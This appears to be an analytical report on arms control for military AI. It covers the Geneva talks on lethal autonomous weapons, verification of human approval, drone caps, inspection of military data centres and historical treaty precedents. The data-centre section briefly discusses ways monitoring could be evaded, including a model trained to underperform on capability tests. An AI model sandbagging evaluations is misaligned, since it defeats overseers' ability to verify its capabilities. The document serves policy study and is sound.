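Developers' guardrails on hacking models restrict customers but not states. Governments have come closer to limiting one another's military AI by function in their talks on *lethal autonomous weapons*, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. In November the parties gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

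### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), the expert group's working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Setting the target's parameters in advance doesn't count as intervention. A weapon can meet the definition even if its owner can use it without killing anyone.

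Hours before the group adopted its final version, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated the agreed interpretation for the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or intended purpose. A state therefore can't exempt a weapon by saying it was built for something else. However, capability depends on software, so an update could bring a weapon under the definition.

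The hardest dispute concerned an exception for weapons that attack targets people have already picked. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Ireland objected that the exception creates a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon flies. Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target in the group. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but said it meant a grouping the attackers had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. On that reading, the definition covers a munition set to attack any tank in a valley, but not one sent against a single observed column of tanks.

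### Restrictions on use, and what the group removed

The December draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It would also prohibit using any autonomous weapon against civilians, or when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects. These rules mostly restate existing law.

The draft's limits on individual missions look more like a functional cap. It says states should limit the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It gives no figures, but a treaty could, for example by allowing a munition to search only for armoured vehicles, for at most 30 minutes and within ten square kilometres, and to attack once. These limits would reduce what a single launch could do but would not limit the number of launches.

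Under the draft, states were also not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. The chair deleted that paragraph the day before the group finished. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text also lost its references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The adopted text still requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

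The deleted parts are the ones that matter most for a cap on military power. The definition covers what a weapon can do, but the remaining rules mainly govern how a state uses it. A state could build 100,000 autonomous munitions and still comply fully, as long as it used none of them unlawfully.

Even the strictest humanitarian proposal would still allow weapons that give a state a large military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, could still be allowed under these rules. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, describes how the Harpy compares radar signals with a library of hostile air defences and dives on a match. A state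 might be able to destroy a rival's air defences with thousands of Harpies without directly targeting anyone. That would meet the ICRC's concern about machines that target people, but the rival would still have reason to fear a surprise attack.

### American and Chinese definitions

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a computer that approves every target would not count as one. But the directive doesn't require approval of each target. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon can waive that review in urgent cases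 or rewrite the directive without consulting anyone abroad.

China's definition, from a 2018 position paper, is much narrower. It lists five features: the weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, attacks regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would do little to constrain China.

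The table applies each definition to three kinds of system. The entries are interpretations, since no treaty body has ruled on them.

| System | US directive | China's 2018 paper | Expert group, on the chair's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching for any hostile radar | Autonomous | Outside: it attacks only radars and does not learn | Autonomous |
| Drone that steers itself into a tank its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |
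| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Not a weapon | Outside | Outside |

China and the United States could both endorse a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons" but mean different machines by the term. The September text narrowed this difference because both countries joined the consensus, but it does not commit either country to a rule.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC also wanted a binding treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of one at the conference.

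The parties instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak reports that the parties settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

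The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States and Russia officially argue that existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate sees no convincing case for new restrictions, thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wants each state to decide how it exercises human control. But according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Russia, the United States and other leading developers oppose the rules because they want more freedom to build these weapons.

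The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. China took a middle position, asking for a mandate that everyone could accept. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) records that China had supported new law that year, but "on use only". A limit on use would let China keep developing and stockpiling the weapons.

### Records of human control

Suppose the parties did agree that a person must approve every target. An inspector who opens a munition can't tell from its hardware whether a person will be involved next time. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann therefore proposed checking engagements after they happen. Their proposal was for a ban on autonomous weapons and had nothing to do with limits on general AI. In outline, it works like this:

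1. For every attack, the weapon's control system records the data that the operator saw and the operator's decision.
2. The system computes a *hash* of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one frame of video.
3. The state keeps the record secret but gives the hash to a treaty organisation.
4. The organisation later asks to see particular records and checks them against the hashes it holds.

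The hash reveals nothing about the video, so a state can commit itself to a record during a war without showing the video to its enemy, and the state can't invent a better record afterwards. Suppose an army makes 3,000 drone attacks in a year and 150 of them lacked real approval. If inspectors open 100 records at random, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 150. If only 30 attacks lacked real approval, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 64 per cent.

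Those figures hold only if the army recorded all its attacks honestly. An army that wanted to hide an autonomous attack would not record it. Its opponent might then present the wreckage, with the place and time of the attack, and ask for the matching hash. This would work for a single strike far from the front, but much less well on a day when hundreds of drones and shells land in the same town.

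The scheme demands a lot of the armed forces that adopt it:

- **Equipment.** Every control station needs a recorder that its owner can't secretly alter, even though the owner has physical possession of it.
- **Communications.** A person has to see the target before the attack, and jamming can prevent that.
- **Disclosure.** An opened record shows how good a sensor is and how a crew works. States might agree to open old records, but probably not recent ones.

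States have already signalled resistance to the last of these. Before the expert group adopted its report in September, Türkiye recorded its understanding that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data. The hashes don't require states to share source code, but inspectors would have to examine the recorders' software to know that the records were genuine.

The evidence also comes too late for the danger that a cap on military advantage is meant to address. An army could seek human approval for every attack in ten years of small conflicts, then switch to autonomous attack in the first hour of a large war. Its earlier records would be genuine and have some value, because they would show that it had trained and equipped enough people to approve its attacks. They would not show that its weapons required human approval to attack.

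### Targeting software that recommends

A record of human approval is also weak evidence of how much thought went into the decision. This matters because armed forces increasingly use software that finds targets but leaves the attack to people. Sari's essay uses target selection to distinguish autonomous weapons from such *decision-support tools*, which inform a person's choice.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored residents of Gaza on their likely links to armed groups. In an April 2024 report for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham cited Israeli intelligence officers who said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and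 described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

Even if every detail of that account is true, neither system meets the expert group's definition, because neither contains a weapon and an officer approves each strike. Yet the approval adds little control if the officer has no time to question the recommendation. With the same software and weapons, an officer can approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift at 20 seconds each, or 24 at 20 minutes each.

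Ukraine has both kinds of system. Its armed forces use software called Avengers to recognise Russian vehicles in video from drones and cameras, and soldiers decide what to attack. Some Ukrainian drones also carry a small vision model for the last part of the flight. The pilot chooses a vehicle, and the drone follows it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. On the chair's reading, these drones are outside the definition because a person picked the specific target. Ukraine can therefore get this improvement from AI without building what the expert group calls an autonomous weapon.

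Negotiators could apply the functional cap to the decision instead of the weapon. For example, a treaty could require the officer to see the original evidence as well as the software's score, and limit each officer's approvals per hour. Gubrud and Altmann's records could then include the time each officer took, which would be a new use of their scheme. Inspections would be intrusive because intelligence staff also use the software to follow troop movements and sort reports, so inspectors would see far more than strikes. A state could also approve more strikes without breaking the hourly limit by assigning more officers.

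### Ceilings on drones and swarms

In *Arms Control for Armed Uninhabited Vehicles* (2013), Altmann argued that a general ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best. If states refused, he wanted an explicit ban on attacks without a human decision, and restrictions on remotely controlled vehicles by type, including limits on numbers. Inspectors can check a limit on numbers without knowing who or what controls each vehicle.

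Since then, drone production has made low ceilings much less plausible. Ukraine's government says the country made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small. A ceiling of a few thousand is now plausible only for large munitions launched from vehicles.

Some analysts worry more about swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own movements. Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that large, armed and fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, partly because the harm they can do grows with the number of drones. A treaty that limited swarms to, say, 50 drones would be easy to evade, because software determines a swarm's size. Twenty permitted groups of 50 could exchange a few messages in flight and become one group of 1,000. Inspectors would do better to count launchers, or to check that munitions have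 no hardware for communicating with each other.

### One drone force under two caps

To compare the two kinds of cap using invented figures, suppose a state has 2,000 loitering munitions that can find vehicles by themselves and 100 officers to approve attacks. Half of the munitions hit their targets. A functional cap would require an officer to approve each target, while a quantitative cap would allow only 500 munitions but let them attack without approval.

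| | Functional cap | Quantitative cap |
|---|---|---|
| Hits if the state uses everything | 1,000 | 250 |
| Time to approve the attacks | 40 minutes at two minutes each, under seven at 20 seconds each | None |
| Evidence of compliance | Records, after an attack | Counts, before an attack |
| Breakout | Minutes if only software enforces approval | 45 days to build 1,500 more at 1,000 a month |
| Danger that remains | A very large attack with hasty approval | One munition attacks the wrong target and starts a crisis |

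The quantitative cap is clearly better at easing the fear of a surprise attack, because it removes three-quarters of the hits while the functional cap only delays them. The owner would also have a strong reason to abandon the functional cap in a serious war, because jamming can cut the link to the officers.

The functional cap is better at preventing accidents because an officer might notice that the "missile launcher" on the screen is a lorry carrying pipes. Reducing the number of munitions makes such mistakes rarer but does not help catch them. However, waiting for the officer slows the attack, and Sari considers it "operationally self-defeating" to put a person back into the process after the machine has found its target. Whether the delay matters depends on the mission. Two minutes is too long against an incoming missile but may be acceptable against a parked radar.

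States could combine the caps. They might allow 2,000 munitions in total and require all but 500 to have a lock in the firing circuit that opens with an officer's code. Inspectors would count all the munitions and open some of them to check for the lock. If a state secretly removed the locks, it would have more autonomous munitions than the treaty allowed, but still no more than 2,000 in all. Of the three options, this seems the most useful against a serious rival. It is also the most intrusive, and no state at the November conference proposed anything like it.

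### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters of binding rules could also pursue them elsewhere. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that willing states should negotiate separately, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Before the 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots named the UN General Assembly as a possible forum if consensus failed. Resolutions on autonomous weapons have wide support there. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that 166 states voted for one in December 2024, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 abstaining. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

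The case for this route is that no single state could weaken the text. The members could restore the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling, adopt the ICRC's ban on targeting people, and try out keeping records of human control in their own forces. They might also influence states that stay outside. The United States never joined the 1997 mine ban treaty, but in 2014 it adopted a policy of using anti-personnel mines only on the Korean peninsula.

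That influence proved fragile. The United States dropped the policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia never joined either, and by early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A member that gave up autonomous munitions while a hostile neighbour kept them would face the same pressure to leave.

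The absence of the main powers is a more basic problem for a cap meant to accompany a limit on general AI. That limit would have to bind the United States and China, and each would want the other's narrow military systems capped. A treaty without them might still reduce harm to civilians, but it would not reassure either government. Bangladesh's delegate told the expert group that states constrain weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping the weapons. On that view, the United States and Russia have little reason to follow a treaty that caps only weaker states.

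The willing states could avoid capping only themselves by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only once certain named powers have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states before it can take effect, and it never has, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But the same condition in a treaty on autonomous weapons would give each named power the veto it already has in Geneva.

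## Inspecting military data centres without exposing secrets

If the United States and China joined a treaty on military AI, each would want to know what the other's military computers were doing. Suppose an intelligence agency owns a classified data centre with 10,000 AI chips, which it uses to translate intercepted messages and search satellite images. The treaty permits this work. The armed forces also train models there, and the treaty caps that training. Inspectors would have to check the training without learning about the intelligence work.

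Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches to checking AI computing. Their study is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and had not gone through formal peer review. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The owner would first declare its chips and their work in confidence, and inspectors would then check that:

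- the declared work took place as described;
- that work complied with the rules;
- known data centres did no other large jobs;
- the owner had no hidden data centres.

A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks. Baker and colleagues call each approach a "layer" because a complete version could perform all four checks alone, so several layers would provide backup for one another. They list limits on military models as one possible use, but warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Applying the layers to a classified site with mixed work is a hypothetical extension of their proposal.

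### The six layers

**Security features in chips.** Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record each job and sign a certificate linking a finished model to the code and data that produced it. Inspectors could then detect a false declaration or a missing job. Some chips already have related features, and AISI has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, and a state would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

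**Network taps.** A separate device copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors check whether it matches the declared job. Owners could install taps between servers in existing data centres, but tapping every link between chips would require new hardware. Even a link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

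**Analogue sensors** record physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors rerun random parts of the declared work on a secure computer, then check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. This could reveal a large secret job in a known data centre. Owners could fit the sensors to existing machines. However, power use alone doesn't give the number of operations, because a chip may do anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its maximum work. Researchers also need better tests for faked results.

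Whistleblower programmes would let staff report any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. The owner would regularly send many employees to an office that the inspectors control, so that it couldn't tell which of them had reported something. States could start such a programme quickly. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have noticed a violation. But a military project could use a much smaller and more loyal team, and AI that writes code will reduce the number of people needed.

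Inspectors can interview staff and compare their accounts. This needs little preparation, but its value depends on how well people can lie. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted communications and hacking to detect violations without the cooperation of the data centre's owner. States already have these methods, but other treaty members may find it hard to verify the evidence.

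The three technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the specific problems. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

### Three claims about one data centre

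An inspector at the classified site might want to check how much computing the site did, what kind of work it was, or what the resulting model can do. The ratings below are judgments about the hypothetical site.

| Claim | Most useful tools | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The site did no more than a stated amount of computing | Chip counts and power meters | Good for large totals, poor for small jobs |
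| The chips did permitted intelligence work and no undeclared training | Certificates, network taps and reruns of sampled jobs | Partial, and dependent on classified data |
| The trained model stays below a capability cap | Tests of the model on a secure computer | Weak: a test can reveal a breach but not prove compliance |

**Amount of computing.** Inspectors could measure chip-hours with a power meter on each server. At the H100 speed assumed in the breakout estimates, 10,000 chips do about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. If inspectors could account for all but 5 per cent of that, the remaining 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be far too little to train the general model behind the hypothetical cyber agent, but enough to repeat the agent's further training about 210 times. To rule out even one such training run, inspectors would have to account for the year's computing to within one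 part in 4,200.

Inspectors would need much less access to verify a limit on how many chips the armed forces own. They would have to look for hidden clusters, but they wouldn't need to know what any chip was doing. However, the limit would also restrict the agency's permitted work.

Power use may show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, but not whether a model in training will translate messages or break into networks. A hacking agent and a translation program are both finished models when in use, so this test would put them in the same category.

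To tell them apart, inspectors need evidence about the code and data. Rerunning a sample of the translation work would require the agency to store intercepted messages and load them into a computer that its rival had helped to secure. To reduce the amount stored, Baker and colleagues suggest that the agency give the inspectors only hashes of its records. The inspectors would choose a few at random, and the agency would keep only those records for later checks. The agency might still refuse if a chosen message could identify a source.

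Another option they mention is to lock some chips into small groups that are impractical for training. Inspectors could then check the wiring instead of the messages. This would work against a large training run, but a group of 16 chips could still complete the cyber agent's further training in 54 days.

Inspectors could assess a model's capability by running agreed tests on it inside a secure computer that reports only a pass or a fail. The rival state would control the computer's hardware, and the model's owner would control what information left the room. This would protect the model, but its owner may have trained it to underperform. Certificates could show that the tested model is the one the owner declared, and a full training record might reveal that it was trained to fail. Neither would reveal tools the owner added after the test.

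### Why reassurance can be dangerous

The agency might reject even tools that worked perfectly. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if cheating doesn't pay. Ignoring the lower value that states place on future gains, the condition is:

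[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, after which everyone knows about it. *d* is the chance that the other state detects the attempt if it hasn't succeeded. *S* is the most the first state can receive under the deal for complying, *G* is the gain from becoming armed, and *k* is the cost of trying.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *p* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The right side is then 5. If the detection chance is 0.2, the left side is 2.8, so the state will cheat. If the chance is 0.8, the left side is 8.2, so the state will comply.

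Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If its inspectors learn enough, that state may do better by breaking the deal and attacking. In some cases no level of access is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction kept inspectors from reassuring other governments and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered the construction of large warships, which states could verify by spying.

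The trade-off between verification and secrecy isn't always severe. Members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), for instance, accepted inspection quotas for tanks, and hosts could cover sensitive equipment. The trade-off would probably be severe at a classified data centre where the same chips run both the capped training and secret intelligence work.

### Three inspections or seven

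Daley extends this argument to AI. Inspectors who check the size of a training run might ask about chip numbers, network traffic and how heavily the chips are used. The answers could also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work.

Data that a state has already handed over can expose more secrets as methods of analysis improve. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. At the classified site, analysts might one day find that translation work always rises a week before a military operation. The agency therefore has to consider what future analysts could learn from a log, as well as what today's analysts can.

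The site could report only a monthly total of its computing, which would reveal much less about the agency's own work than a minute-by-minute record. But a monthly total would also hide the cyber agent's two hours of further training, which would use only 0.3 per cent of the site's computing that month.

Technology can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. Daley's example is the early 1963 negotiation over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Inspections could reassure the Americans but also give them opportunities to spy. The two sides disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

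Neither three nor seven inspections a year followed from the science. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and ten of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. An opponent of the treaty could call either chance inadequate.

Daley expects these problems to reinforce one another:

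1. A state fears what its rival could infer, so it restricts access.
2. Restricted access leaves doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the original fear.

More capable monitoring can therefore leave less room for an agreement. This is a prediction, since no government has yet negotiated such access to AI data centres, and it applies mainly to monitoring that needs the owner's cooperation. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) also considers how technology changes what states can observe by themselves and what they can conceal. Better satellites, for example, could raise the chance of detection in Coe and Vaynman's model without putting an inspector in the building, but they would reveal little about what kind of work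 a data centre was doing.

Daley proposes *filterability*, which means that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Technical experts would test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley accepts that nobody knows whether filterability would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

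The secure computer that returns only a pass or a fail is a simple form of filterability. It protects a model's weights well, because a thief would need an enormous number of answers to reconstruct them, but it protects small secrets less well. If a hidden test checked whether the model recognised a particular submarine, the rival could learn from a single "yes" that the navy had recorded it. The model's owner would want to approve the questions in advance, but could then prepare the model to pass.

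### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 offers a partial remedy for sites that hold both treaty evidence and other secrets. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The host must grant some access but may manage it to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, it can:

- remove papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
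- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- let inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random.

A host that restricts access, for example by declaring a room secret, must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way.

Some of these measures would suit the data centre. The agency could cover its screens and let inspectors choose 20 server racks at random. A computer test that returns only a pass or a fail would resemble the limiting of chemical analysis to listed substances. But logging off the computers would hide the activity that inspectors came to check, so the treaty would have to replace that rule with supervised tests.

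A bigger difference is how quickly evidence can disappear. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Chemical residues can last much longer than that, but a state can delete a model in minutes. Inspectors would therefore need records that the site had committed to before the challenge, such as hashes of its jobs or meter readings stored in sealed devices. Managed access could then help to resolve a specific suspicion, which is how Daley would use it.

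The convention's managed access rules are also a weaker precedent than they appear. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody has tested the rules in a real dispute over a secret military site.

### What a power meter can't measure

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, identify a more basic difference from earlier arms control. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. They cite the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the outwardly identical SS-25, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers are trying to explain how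 models work internally, but their methods don't yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

Chip monitoring partly answers this objection because chips, electricity and network traffic are physical, and two governments could calibrate the same meter. These measurements can support claims about how much computing was done and sometimes what kind, but they reveal very little about capability. The neutron pattern came from the warheads the inspectors were trying to identify, whereas a model's power use during training doesn't show whether it can find submarines or break into a network.

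Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring computing power only for military AI. They suspect that computing power tracks particular risks more closely in military AI than in general AI, and they call for experiments to test this. Even if they are right, inspectors at a site that runs both military and other computing would first have to know which computing was military.

A state could make inspection easier by moving the capped training to a separate building with its own power supply. Inspectors could meter everything there, and at the intelligence site they would check only that the chips remained in small groups. This would keep them away from intercepted messages, though they could still miss a small training job. The state could also no longer move chips freely between intelligence work and training, which it might most want to do in a crisis.

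## Choosing in advance which military uses to cap

Negotiators have to decide which military uses of AI to cap before inspectors can check capped training at a military data centre. They might leave out a use that later proves decisive. This *coverage problem* is worse for AI than for most weapons because nobody yet knows which uses will matter most in a war. A limit on general AI partly avoids the problem by restricting systems that could serve many of these uses at once. Caps on narrow systems need either a list of domains or a rule that doesn't depend on a list.

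Treaties on warships, missiles, missile defences and chemical weapons each handled the problem differently. Applying their methods to the AI domains below is hypothetical.

### Battleships, cruisers and carriers

Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped aircraft carriers and *capital ships*, chiefly battleships. The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), sets these totals:

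| State | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States and British Empire | 525,000 tons each | 135,000 tons each |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France and Italy | 175,000 tons each | 60,000 tons each |

A new capital ship could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and a state could build as many of these as it liked.

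Navies built cruisers up to that limit. Shortly before the 1927 talks in Geneva, Time magazine counted 14 such ships in Britain, four in Japan, three in France and two in Italy, with two more under construction in the United States. Each cost about $10 million. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, an online history, the limit became a minimum for cruiser designs as well as a maximum.

Costlow, an analyst at an American think tank who is sceptical of arms control, argues that limits on one weapon usually move competition to others. He cites the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. But a cap can still be useful if it pushes states towards a weaker weapon, and a 10,000-ton cruiser was less than a third of the size of the largest permitted battleship. Navies had wanted large cruisers before the 1922 treaty, so it did not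 cause all of the cruiser building.

The list did include aircraft carriers, which later dominated the Pacific war. The treaty called existing carriers "experimental", so its drafters capped them before anyone knew how valuable they would be. But the drafters also let each state convert into large carriers two ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan's scrapping list included the unfinished Akagi and Kaga, which it completed as carriers and used to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941.

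The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 closed some of the gaps. It limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The 1922 definition of a carrier had covered only ships above 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun a smaller one, so the new treaty counted carriers "whatever [their] displacement". But it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan then fitted heavy armament to torpedo boats designed to meet that limit, and one, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934.

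### Missile launchers without their warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement on long-range missiles on 26 May 1972. It was meant to last five years, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as "a holding action" while talks continued. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits:

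| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Launchers were a proxy for striking power, and satellites could count silos. But the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides could replace a missile's single warhead with several, each aimed at a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an unofficial copy of American briefing notes, says this would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without adding a launcher.

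The negotiators knew about these warheads. The United States had developed them five years before the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, and the briefing notes cite American "warhead superiority" as a reason for rejecting equal limits on launchers. The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on its own, larger missiles. In 1974 Henry Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such missiles would be like.

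States can therefore leave a weapon off a list because they failed to foresee it or because they are ahead in it, and better forecasting wouldn't solve the second problem. For example, a country that led in hacking agents might accept caps on drones, submarine detection and missile defence, but insist that hacking was too hard to define.

### Missile defences that nobody had built

The same two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day. It allowed each side 200 interceptor missiles, later 100, and banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors, so they added Agreed Statement D, under which the two sides would discuss specific limits if either created defences based on "other physical principles".

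In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a defence against missiles, some of which might be based in space. The dispute over the treaty's meaning began in October 1985, when his administration adopted a broader interpretation. It turned on the definition of an ABM system, which the treaty described as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars:

- **Broad interpretation.** The definition covers only those three components. The ban on developing and testing space-based systems therefore doesn't apply to lasers, which fall only under Statement D. A state can develop and test them freely and must reach agreement only before deploying them.
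- **Narrow interpretation.** The word "currently" shows that the three components are examples. A laser that shoots down missiles is also an ABM system, so the ban on developing and testing space-based systems applies to it. Statement D matters only for new kinds of fixed, land-based defence.

The administration said it would keep its programme within the narrow interpretation for the time being, and Congress restricted money for tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993. The United States left the treaty in June 2002.

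The clause stated the negotiators' concern about new technology but left the limits to a future agreement. By the time they needed that agreement, the state with the more promising technology had a reason to interpret the clause in its own favour.

### Chemical weapons and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Under its *general purpose criterion*, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds it only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The criterion therefore covers nerve agents invented for war, even if they are new and unknown.

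Inspectors can't work from intentions alone, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. A chemical not on the schedules gets less scrutiny but is still illegal as a weapon.

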